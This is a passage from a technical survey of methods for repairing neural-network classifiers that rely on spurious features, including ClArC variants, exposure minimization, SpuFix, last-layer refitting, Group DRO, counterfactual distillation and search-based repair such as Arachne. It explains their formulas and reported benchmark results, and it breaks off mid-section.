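Anders and colleagues introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a framework with two ways of using a feature direction. Dreyer and colleagues later added a third. All three apply at one chosen layer and leave the layers up to that point unchanged.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the direction while the network is in use. Let v be the direction scaled to length one, and let a₀ be the average activation of pictures without the artefact. The method inserts a step that replaces each activation vector a with

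a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − a₀)

After this step, vᵀa′ equals vᵀa₀ for every picture, so the later layers always receive the clean average amount of artefact. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. If the next layer is linear with weights w, the edit is equivalent to replacing w with w − (wᵀv)v and adjusting the constant.

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artefact instead of removing it. It uses the same formula but takes a₀ from the pictures with the artefact, and applies the step to pictures of every class during further training. An artefact that appears with all classes doesn't help to tell them apart, so the later layers can't lower their error by using it. Anders and colleagues tested the idea on networks trained on handwritten digits, where a fifth of the pictures of one digit had a distinctive colour. When they coloured every test picture, some of the networks fell to about 10%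 accuracy, which is chance. They then trained the networks further with a fifth of the pictures of all digits coloured, editing the pictures themselves instead of the activations. Afterwards, every network did nearly as well on the coloured pictures as on ordinary ones, at about 99%.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) acts on the network's sensitivity to the direction. Let f_c(a) be the score of class c as a function of the activations at the chosen layer. The rate at which that score changes when the activations move along h is

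s_c = ∇f_c(a) · h

During fine-tuning, the method adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

L = L_class + λ (Σ m_c s_c)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the numbers m_c select the classes it covers. To cover all classes, Dreyer and colleagues draw each m_c at random as 1 or −1 for every picture. If every m_c were 1, a positive sensitivity in one class could cancel a negative one in another. Averaged over the random draws, the penalty becomes Σ s_c², which is zero only if no class score responds to the artefact.

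RR-ClArC can be restricted to a single class by setting m_c to 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. This is useful when the artefact is valid evidence for other classes. Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to ImageNet pictures of the fish "tench". P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", which need similar features. RR-ClArC restricted to tench did not lower accuracy on those classes.

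### Why projection usually needs further training

P-ClArC's main attraction is that it needs no training to run. But it relies on a strong assumption, stated by Anders and colleagues, that everything else the network uses is perpendicular to v. If useful features overlap with v, projection removes part of them too, and the later layers are not retrained to compensate.

Projecting out a direction can leave the later layers poorly adjusted, even if the direction captures the feature perfectly. In the toy classifier, removing the tag's weight entirely caused it to miss the faint horse until the threshold was also lowered. Fine-tuning after a projection makes similar adjustments throughout the later layers. For the same reason, Anders and colleagues describe P-ClArC as suppression and reserve "unlearning" for A-ClArC.

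Dreyer and colleagues' comparison of four artefacts shows how much the outcome of projection varies. They planted three of them: extra brightness in hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, a hidden message in the lowest bits of skin-lesion pictures, and the tench timestamp. The fourth was already in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where collars are correlated with hair that isn't blond, and a hair-colour classifier had learned this correlation. Each cell gives VGG-16's accuracy on clean pictures, then on pictures with the artefact.

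| Repair | Bone age | Skin lesions | ImageNet | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

Projection (P-ClArC) almost matched RR-ClArC on brightness and equalled it on the timestamp, so it can work without any later training. But it ruined the classifier on hair colour, and it also failed on other networks. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean skin-lesion pictures, for example, fell from 84.2% to 19.7%. Dreyer and colleagues had fine-tuned the networks before projecting, so the later layers never trained on projected activations. A-ClArC and RR-ClArC used the same directions but let those layers adapt, and neither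 caused such a collapse on any dataset or network. This is decent evidence for training after a projection, but it is indirect because the comparison did not include P-ClArC followed by fine-tuning.

The original P-ClArC results looked better partly because of how Anders and colleagues tested the method. In one test on skin lesions, they simulated the artefact by adding the direction v to the activations, which lowered the network's average confidence in the right class from 0.97 to 0.30. Projection brought it back to 0.96, but it was removing what the test had added, so this would have worked for almost any direction. Their test with coloured digits is more convincing because they changed the images themselves. Projection helped there, while projecting out a random direction did a lot of damage.

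RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on pictures with the artefact in every comparison, tying once with P-ClArC. However, it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by up to 5.5 points, again with EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions. The network also sometimes remained sensitive to the artefact. Dreyer and colleagues measured how often moving along the artefact direction raised the class score, where 50% would mean no consistent effect. For ResNet-18 on skin lesions, the share was 100% before repair, 98% after A-ClArC and 76% after RR-ClArC. These percentages don't reflect the size of each effect, so they may overstate the remaining dependence.

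None of these repairs works from only a handful of pictures. The fine-tuning ran for ten passes over the training set, and all three methods require labels showing which pictures contain the artefact. Delzer and Bender point out that such labels are rarely available in practice.

### When the clean pictures never show the defect

Someone with only clean pictures can't estimate a direction for the defect, and may not even know what the defect is. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, suggest turning down every feature the network doesn't use on the available pictures. They assume the user has checked the network's predictions on these pictures, using heat maps that show what each prediction is based on, and found nothing wrong. The features the network needed for those predictions are then probably legitimate, and the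 others are a risk without a known benefit.

They call the method Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization. Take a weight w from one unit to a unit in the next layer. Let a be the activation of the first unit, and let d measure how strongly the network's output depends on the second. The weight's contribution to the output is then roughly a·w·d. Writing w_old for the original weight and E for the average over the available pictures, the method chooses w to minimise

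E[(a w d − a w_old d)²] + λ E[(w d)²]

The first term keeps the contributions on the available pictures as they were. If the unit is silent on a picture, then a = 0 and changing the weight costs nothing there. The second term doesn't contain a, so it charges for the connection whether or not the unit is ever active. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

(w − w_old) E[a²d²] + λ w E[d²] = 0

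and therefore

w = w_old · E[a²d²] / (E[a²d²] + λ E[d²])

If a and d are independent, E[a²d²] equals E[a²]E[d²], and E[d²] cancels. What remains is a scaling factor that depends only on the first unit:

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

Every weight leaving the unit shrinks by the same factor, c, so the repairer can multiply the unit's activation by c instead of changing the weights. This requires no gradient descent.

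With λ = 1, a frequently active unit with E[a²] = 9 gets c = 9/10, so it keeps 90% of its activation. A rarely active unit with E[a²] = 0.01 gets c = 0.01/1.01 and keeps about 1%. If that unit detects copyright tags, a tag that used to produce an activation of 5 now produces about 0.05. But the formula also suppresses useful units that are rarely active. A unit that responds with an activation of 3 to one picture in a hundred has E[a²] = 0.09 and keeps only about 8%.

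Scaling single units fails when the same unit responds to both a legitimate feature and the defect. The second version, PCA-EGEM, instead scales directions found by principal component analysis, which are perpendicular and ordered by how much the activations of the available pictures vary along them. The method subtracts the average activation, expresses the remainder in these directions, scales each one by its own c and converts the result back. Suppose a horse raises two units equally, while a tag raises only the first. Both units are active on clean pictures, so unit-by-unit scaling keeps both. The clean activations vary along (1, 1) and hardly at all along (1, −1), so PCA-EGEM shrinks the second direction. It still keeps the part of the tag's effect that lies along (1, 1), so an artefact will partly survive if its activations are similar to those of a legitimate feature.

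Principal component analysis also ranks directions by variation, which isn't the same as importance. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) instead chooses the directions that contribute most to the prediction. It measures contribution by multiplying the activation along a direction by the network's response to it, so a direction that varies a lot but doesn't affect the prediction has a contribution of zero. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that their scaling could use directions of this kind, which might separate the defect from useful features more cleanly.

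### How well blind suppression works

Linhardt and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning and with two ways of refitting only the final layer. Each method used 700 correctly classified pictures per class, none showing the artefact. They had no way to measure the defect itself, so they set the strength of the repair by allowing accuracy on held-out clean pictures to fall by up to 5%. They then added the artefact to every test picture.

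The first network had learned to recognise the digit 8 partly by three bright pixels in a corner, which appeared on 70% of the 8s in training. It lost about 30% of its accuracy when every test picture had those pixels. All the repairs, including plain fine-tuning, brought it to within 4% of its original clean accuracy, so this case was easy.

The methods differed more on skin lesions. The network had learned to use the coloured patches beside some benign lesions, though only 1.5% of the pictures in that class had one. PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on pictures with patches by more than ten percentage points, the largest gain of any method, while maintaining clean accuracy. Fine-tuning improved clean accuracy but barely changed accuracy on pictures with patches, so training on pictures without an artefact evidently does little to stop a network from using it.

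The results on ImageNet were mixed. Pictures of cartons often have a watermark and a web address, and the networks had to tell cartons from similar classes such as crates. PCA-EGEM was the most robust method on two of the three carton tasks, and fine-tuning was the most robust on the third. Pictures of mountain bikes sometimes have a grey border, and no repair beat the original network on this class. The border had only a small effect on the original network, so the loss of useful features probably outweighed the benefit of suppressing it.

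The type of artefact also affects how well the repair works. Linhardt and colleagues repeated the digit test with blur, a colour shift and missing lower halves in place of the corner pixels, using 50 pictures per class. Scaling single units now lowered accuracy, while PCA-EGEM did well throughout. Unlike the corner pixels, these artefacts changed many units, which is the case PCA-EGEM is designed for. In tests with smaller samples, the repair usually still reduced the effect of the artefact but lowered accuracy on clean images more than it did with larger samples.

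The clearest results come from a text model, a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Linhardt and colleagues added one harmless sentence to a quarter of the positive reviews in training. When they added it to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, which is chance. They then repaired the model with 2,000 reviews that included no examples of the defect. The repair raised accuracy with the sentence added from 50% to 88.8% and lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.4% to 90.1%.

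They also tried a network that detects blond hair in CelebA portraits, this time without choosing an artefact in advance. They used 200 correctly classified pictures of each class in which the heat map lay mostly on the hair. After the repair, the network treated collars as much weaker evidence against blond hair, and it recognized more of the blond men and more of the blond people wearing neckties. It recognized fewer of the blond people in hats and in blurry pictures. When the hair is hard to see, the network relies on indirect clues, and the repair had removed some of them.

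Exposure minimization is therefore a reasonable precaution for a network of unknown origin, but not a guarantee, since the user can't measure its benefit.

### Removing one component of a class score

Blind suppression turns down many features because nobody has identified which ones are harmful. If a person picks out the harmful ones, the edit can be much narrower. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. Their repair, SpuFix, splits a class's score into components and removes the spurious ones.

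Write ψ(x) for the list of picture x's features, each multiplied by its final-layer weight for class k. Neuhaus and colleagues apply principal component analysis to ψ over the training pictures of class k, which gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on. Each direction contributes

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) · v_lᵀ(ψ(x) − ψ̄)

where ψ̄ is the average of ψ over the class. The contributions add up to the full score, apart from a constant:

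z_k(x) = constant + Σ α_l(x)

One component for "hummingbird" turned out to respond to the red plastic feeders that people hang out for these birds. A feeder alone was enough to make the network predict a hummingbird, even when the only animal in the picture was a bee. For each component that a person has marked as spurious, SpuFix subtracts the contribution when it is positive:

z_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0)

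If the feeder component adds 3 to the hummingbird score, SpuFix subtracts 3, but if the component lowers the score by 1, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged. The scores for other classes stay the same.

A person looked at ten components per class, which took about 45 seconds a class and 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the list, it contained 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The work doesn't have to be repeated for each network. To transfer a component, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in the new network's features that varies most closely with α_l over the training pictures of the class. This needs no new labels, but it does need the roughly 1,200 training pictures per class.

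The repair was tested on 75 photographs collected for each of 100 spurious features, each showing the feature without the class's object. The score is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability for the class to a picture of the object than to one of these photographs, so a perfect score is 1.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Measure before | Measure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
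| ResNet-50 used to find the features | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 81.1% | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |

The improvement is large for the first network and small for the others. The first figure probably overstates the benefit of SpuFix, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs partly by ranking candidates on α_l in that same network, and α_l is the quantity SpuFix removes. The smaller gains on the other networks are a fairer measure. They came with practically no loss of accuracy, so there is little reason not to use the edit where someone has already identified the features.

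### Changing a single weight

Hakemi and colleagues make the narrowest possible edit, changing one weight in the final layer. The difficulty is choosing the weight, which they do by treating the spurious feature as a class of its own, called a fictitious class.

For a hair-colour classifier that relies on gender, they copy the network and give the copy a new final layer that predicts gender. They train only this layer, so the copy keeps the original's features. Then they score each connection in the new layer by how active it is for the fictitious class and how strongly the error depends on it, favouring connections that are active for few other classes. They use the highest-scoring connection to choose which weight to edit in the original network.

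The formula for the new weight comes from geometry. Let w_j be the weight to edit and S the sum of the squares of the other weights for that class. The full edit replaces w_j with

−(S + 1) / w_j

This makes the plane that separates the class from the rest perpendicular to its old position. If the two weights are 2 and 1, editing the first changes it to −(1 + 1)/2 = −1. The classifier still uses the feature, but with the opposite sign. It would ignore the feature only if the weight were 0. The example therefore doesn't support the argument by Hakemi and colleagues that the classifier can no longer use the feature to tell pictures apart. Changing one weight is also not necessarily a small edit, because the new weight can be very large. If w_j is 0.1 and S is 1, the new weight is −20.

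In practice, the weight moves only a fraction r of the way from its old value to the new one. In the example, r = 2/3 gives a weight of exactly 0. Much of the edit's effect therefore depends on the choice of r, though the theory attributes it to the formula.

The results are still good. Hakemi and colleagues edited ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs in different surroundings. The table compares their worst-group accuracy with that of the best of the ten other methods they list, all of which train or retrain the network.

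| Dataset | Before | After | Best other method | Pictures used to find the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% | 92.9% | 16,788 |
| CelebA | 48.8% | 84.9% | 91.0% | 202,599 |
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 749 |

If editing one weight can do this, the networks must already have had features good enough to classify the neglected groups, which supports the view behind suppression. However, the edit appears to have lowered average accuracy by about five points on both Waterbirds and CelebA, judging by the gaps that Hakemi and colleagues report between worst-group and average accuracy.

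The method also needs more information than a one-weight edit suggests. The smallest search used 749 pictures. The figure for CelebA is the size of the entire dataset, so that search apparently included the test portraits, though with labels for gender and not hair colour. Hakemi and colleagues say their method works without group labels. This is true of finding the weight, but choosing r requires group labels, because they stop increasing r when a different group becomes the worst one. Yang and colleagues' rewriting gained much less on Waterbirds, about six points in the worst group, but it used only ten examples.

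Changing a single weight can also be insufficient. Hakemi and colleagues took a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even and tried to make it forget one digit at a time, which worked for every digit except 3. They suspect that 3 has no features of its own, since an 8 contains everything a 3 does. If so, no connection is used only for recognizing 3s.

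## Correcting the data and retraining

Rewriting and suppression change the network but not its training data. One view is that, because a network learns a defect from its data, the reliable fix is to retrain it on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the class. This removes the advantage of using the feature. Gradient descent determines which weights to change, so the repairer doesn't have to find a unit, direction or layer to edit.

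Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting bird photographs onto new backgrounds. Its 4,795 training pictures include 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water, but only 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. Guessing the class from the background alone would be right for 95% of these pictures, but for only half of a set with 56 pictures from each group.

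### Refitting only the final layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) needs the least computation of the methods that use balanced data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, start with a network trained in the ordinary way on biased data. They replace its final layer with a new one trained on a small set that has the same number of pictures from each group. To build this set, they keep every picture from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.

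The rest of the network stays frozen, so the task reduces to logistic regression on the features f(x):

minimise (average of ℓ(W f(x) + b, y) over the balanced set) + λ‖W‖₁

Here ℓ is the classification loss, y is the correct class and ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The second term pushes many weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are few pictures and thousands of features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit ten times with different random subsets and average the weights. Only λ needs tuning.

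This can work only if the frozen layers already compute the right features. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures. They tested each network on pictures with ordinary backgrounds and on pictures with plain grey backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
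|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had no training images of birds on the wrong background, and it did badly on such images. On a grey background, though, it did nearly as well as a network trained on images without backgrounds. It had learned features for the birds but gave more weight to the background.

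All these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so the biased training may have preserved bird features rather than created them. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image, which defined the class, in the bottom half. When the top digit always matched the class, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% in the worst group. A new classifier fitted to their features still classified the bottom half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the top digit matched the class in 99% of the pictures, the new classifier did well on all three kinds of image. So a network usually learns the proper features, but it may not if they are hard to learn and the spurious feature is easy and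 perfectly reliable.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on hair colour in CelebA. Average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell by about four points on both. Some loss on that measure is unavoidable, because the background helps classify pictures with the original bias.

The pictures for refitting came from held-out data. Reusing training pictures worked less well, probably because the network had already memorised them. Delzer and Bender put the refitting data at a quarter of the training set's size, which for Waterbirds would be up to about 1,200 pictures. That is much less than retraining needs, but far more than the few dozen pictures used in some other repairs.

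Refitting the final layer also can't make up for weak features. ImageNet classifiers tend to go by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer of one classifier on pictures with altered textures. This raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training a whole network on the same pictures raised the share to 81.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 60.3%.

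The single-weight edits of Hakemi and colleagues (2025) support the claim that the network has usually learned the proper features already. However, DFR is fragile when the smallest group is tiny. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested DFR with 1,000 pictures and a correlation of 0.96 between the spurious feature and the class, which leaves about ten pictures in each small group if the classes are equally common. Average group accuracy rose from 55.3% to 71.9% on the Camelyon17 tissue images, but only from 51.1% to 52.1% on Squares. For Squares, the balanced set may have been too small, or the network may never have learned to measure the brightness of the square.

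Delzer and Bender favour the first explanation in general. The smallest group limits how many pictures DFR can use from every other group, and a handful of pictures may not represent a group well. Several spurious features make this worse because they increase the number of groups. Two classes and one yes-or-no feature give four groups, while three such features give sixteen. Delzer and Bender also co-wrote the 2025 study, and both belong to a team that develops a competing method, so an independent test would be valuable.

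### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and changes the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, and the 56 water birds on land make up only 1.2% of that average. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the loss of the worst group instead:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

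Here θ stands for all the network's weights, and L_g is the average loss on group g.

An earlier algorithm switched at each step to whichever group was currently worst, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Theirs gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to one, and shifts them gradually. Each step picks a group at random, takes a picture from it, computes the loss ℓ and makes two updates:

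q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q ℓ), then divide all the group weights by their sum

θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ

The constants η_q and η_θ set the step sizes. Suppose η_q is 0.5 and two groups, with losses of 0.1 and 2, each start at a weight of 0.5. If the losses stay the same, one update for each group moves the weights to 0.28 and 0.72, and a second moves them to 0.13 and 0.87. Pictures from the second group then change the network far more than pictures from the first, until the second group's loss comes down.

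The algorithm uses the group each picture belongs to, so every training picture needs a label for the spurious feature as well as for the class. The finished network doesn't use these labels.

Group DRO also needs unusually strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. A large network can memorise every training picture, which brings all the group losses, and therefore their maximum, close to zero. The objective is then nearly the same for a network that recognises water birds as for one that has memorised 56 pictures. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this in two ways, by raising the usual penalty on large weights by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA, and by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test pictures.

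| Regularisation | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: Group DRO | CelebA: ordinary | CelebA: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, Group DRO made no difference on CelebA. Strong regularisation without Group DRO reduced accuracy on the worst group, because a network that can't fit every picture minimises its average loss by getting the rarest ones wrong. Combining the two worked on both datasets. With the strong penalty, the combination's average accuracy was about one point lower than that of ordinary training under standard settings.

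Overfitting was still worse for small groups. Under the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant to tune. The added term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 pictures as for one of 3,498. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

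Much of the benefit on images comes from balancing the groups alone. In a comparison that used more extensive tuning, sampling all groups with equal frequency raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% under ordinary training to 88.0% on Waterbirds, and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

### Generating the missing pictures

Balancing requires at least some pictures from the rare groups. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which dates from 2023, generates them instead. Its steps are:

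1. Take a picture with label y and choose another class. An image generator changes the picture as little as possible until the network predicts that class.
2. A teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the class has really changed.
3. If the class hasn't changed, add the new picture to the training data under its original label, y.
4. After going through all the pictures, fine-tune the network on the enlarged data.
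5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the best network.

For the tagged horse, the smallest change that stops the network from predicting "horse" might be to erase the tag. The teacher still labels the untagged picture "horse", so it joins the data with that label. For a cat, the smallest change might be to add a tag, which produces a tagged cat with the label "cat". The original data lacked these kinds of picture. Delzer and Bender describe discarding pictures whose class really has changed, because these usually belong to groups that are already large.

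Choosing the best network is hard because the validation pictures share the bias of the training pictures. Bender and colleagues choose by feedback accuracy, the share of generated changes to validation pictures that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. A network that relies on the tag will score badly, because changing the tag alone can change its prediction. This measure doesn't require anyone to label the spurious feature.

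The first step is technically the hardest. Noise too faint for a person to see can also change a network's prediction without revealing anything about what the network relies on. The generator therefore works with a smoothed copy of the classifier and passes its changes through a diffusion model, so that the result still looks like a real picture. It also changes only one feature at a time, and a different one each time it edits the same picture. On Camelyon17, this generator raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three older generators brought no improvement.

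In October 2025, Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with other repairs on five datasets. "Smiling" contains celebrity portraits with a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces. "Follicles" contains 1,507 microscope images of rat ovaries, in which mature follicles tend to be larger, although size doesn't define maturity. RR-ClArC is the suppression method that penalises sensitivity to a feature direction. The figures are average group accuracies.

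| Repair | Squares | Smiling | Hair colour | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on four of the five. Bender and colleagues point out that the other repairs had perfect group labels and CFKD had none. But CFKD had an advantage too, because in most of the experiments its teacher was a second network trained on a larger dataset without the spurious correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the defective one.

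A human teacher is more realistic, but there is less evidence that one works. Bender and colleagues tested one on Squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6 and a single round of repair. The human's judgements improved the network, but less than the teacher network's did. Random judgements reduced the network's accuracy to chance, so the benefit doesn't come merely from having more pictures. CFKD also helped when the training data had no spurious correlation. Bender and colleagues attribute this to other, unknown spurious features, but the teacher network may also have passed on what it had learned from its additional data.

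CFKD's clearest advantage is that it still works when the correlation is perfect and the rare groups are empty, where neither DFR nor Group DRO can be used. However, a teacher must judge every generated picture, and there may be thousands. Delzer and Bender add that the method could quickly become impractical with many classes, because each picture would need a separate change for every other class.

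### Starting from failures

A repairer who has a list of mistakes but doesn't know what causes them can collect more pictures like the misclassified ones. Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) do this in *Data-Centric Debugging*. They took 1,031 photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, all from 160 difficult ImageNet classes. They searched Flickr for the names of those classes, which gave them a pool of about 950,000 pictures with unreliable labels.

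For each mistake, Singla and colleagues pick 46 similar pictures from the search results for the correct class. They measure similarity by the distance between two pictures' features, which they compute with a separate vision transformer trained without labels. Restricting the search to the correct class is important because, without this restriction, a photograph of a king snake brought up similar scenes with no snake in them. They added the resulting 47,426 pictures to the original training data and trained a network from scratch.

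They tested it on 719 other photographs that the first network had misclassified.

| Pictures added | Accuracy on the 719 failures | ImageNet accuracy, 160 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0% | 62.89% |
| The whole pool | 23.09% | 49.22% |
| 47,426 at random from the same classes | 20.17% | 63.91% |
| 47,426 similar to known failures | 29.62% | 64.62% |

The original network scores 0% because the test consists only of its own mistakes. Retraining would probably correct some of them even without new pictures, so random additions are a fairer baseline. Adding similar pictures instead of random ones raised the score by 9.45 points, or 68 more correct photographs. The gain is modest, and about 70% of the failures remained, but overall accuracy didn't fall. Adding the whole pool did far more harm, presumably because so many of its labels were wrong.

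*Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) generates failures instead of waiting for them to occur. It compresses each training picture with a variational autoencoder, a generative model that turns a picture into a short list of numbers and can rebuild a picture from such a list. It then changes the numbers slightly and rebuilds the picture. If the classifier's prediction for the new picture differs from the original label, the method keeps the picture as a possible failure.

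It then sorts these pictures into clusters. People label ten samples from each cluster, and if the classifier is wrong on more than half of them, the whole cluster receives the majority label. One cluster, for example, contained 50 km/h signs that a traffic-sign classifier read as 80 km/h. The model generates 256 new pictures from each such cluster for fine-tuning, which minimises

L(original training data) + λ L(generated failures)

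The first term protects what the classifier already does well, and λ sets how strongly training favours the repair.

| Dataset | Clusters | Accuracy on generated failures, before and after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 29.1% / 96.4% | 98.3% / 99.1% |
| House numbers | 6 | 31.2% / 99.9% | 93.2% / 92.8% |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 27.8% / 85.6% | 98.7% / 97.7% |

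The gains on generated failures are large, but the test pictures came from the same clusters and generative model as the fine-tuning pictures, so the gains don't establish that the classifier now recognizes real 50 km/h signs better. On ordinary traffic signs, its error rate rose from 1.3% to 2.3%. Some of the supposed failures may also have been ambiguous pictures. For house numbers, an average of 67% of annotators chose the majority label on pictures from the failure clusters, compared with 83% on other generated pictures.

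### What each method requires

These repairs differ in the number of pictures they need, and also in the labels, people and additional models.

| Method | Labels or people | Other resources | Original training data | Part retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Group labels for a balanced set | None | Not needed | Final layer |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training and validation pictures | None | Needed | Whole network |
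| CFKD | A human or model teacher to judge each change | A diffusion model for the same kind of picture | Needed | Whole network |
| Data-Centric Debugging | Correct labels for the known failures | A large pool of roughly labelled pictures and a network to compare them | Needed | Whole network, from scratch |
| Defuse | People to label each cluster | A variational autoencoder | Needed | Whole network |

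Obtaining group labels is often the main obstacle. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them automatically by clustering heat maps that show what each prediction was based on. This worked poorly when the spurious feature was complex or the rare groups were very small, which are the cases that most need repair.

DFR is the only one of the five methods that can work without the original training data, so it is the natural choice for someone who has downloaded a network. That person still needs pictures from every group, which for a backdoor requires a copy of the trigger.

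## Repair by search and by constraint solving

Retraining can remove a network's incentive to use a spurious feature, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will classify any particular picture correctly. Programmers usually want that kind of assurance for each test, so when a program fails one, they change a few lines, then check that it passes that test and still passes all the others. Several teams of software engineers have applied this approach to neural networks. They treat misclassified pictures as failed tests and correctly classified pictures as passed tests, and they want a repair to fix the failures without causing new ones.

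They also borrow a way of finding faults from debugging tools. These tools compare passing and failing runs of a program and rank its parts by how suspicious they are, as Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) explain in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*. The analogy isn't perfect, because nobody expects a network to classify everything correctly, so a single misclassified picture doesn't necessarily mean there is a bug.

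### Arachne: searching for new weights

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) presents Arachne, a tool that changes a handful of weights in the final layer. It scores each weight w in two ways. The gradient ∂L/∂w measures how strongly the error on the failing pictures depends on the weight. The forward contribution o·w, where o is the activation that the weight multiplies, measures how much the weight adds to the output. Arachne takes the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each failing picture, and keeps those that no other candidate beats on both scores. Given five failing pictures, it selected about five of the 40,960 weights in the final layer of a CIFAR-10 network.

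Arachne then looks for better values by particle swarm optimisation. Each of 100 particles is a list x of candidate values for the chosen weights, and it moves by a step s:

s ← χ(s + u₁(p − x) + u₂(g − x)), then x ← x + s

Here p is the best list this particle has found so far, g is the best list any particle has found, u₁ and u₂ are random numbers, and χ is a constant that keeps the steps from growing. The search runs for up to 100 rounds and needs no gradients. The particles start from random values with the same mean and spread as the layer's weights, and the search does not penalise large changes, so an Arachne patch may change each of its few weights a lot.

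The fitness of a candidate depends on the failing pictures and on 200 pictures that the network already classifies correctly:

fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (L_fail + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (L_pass + 1)

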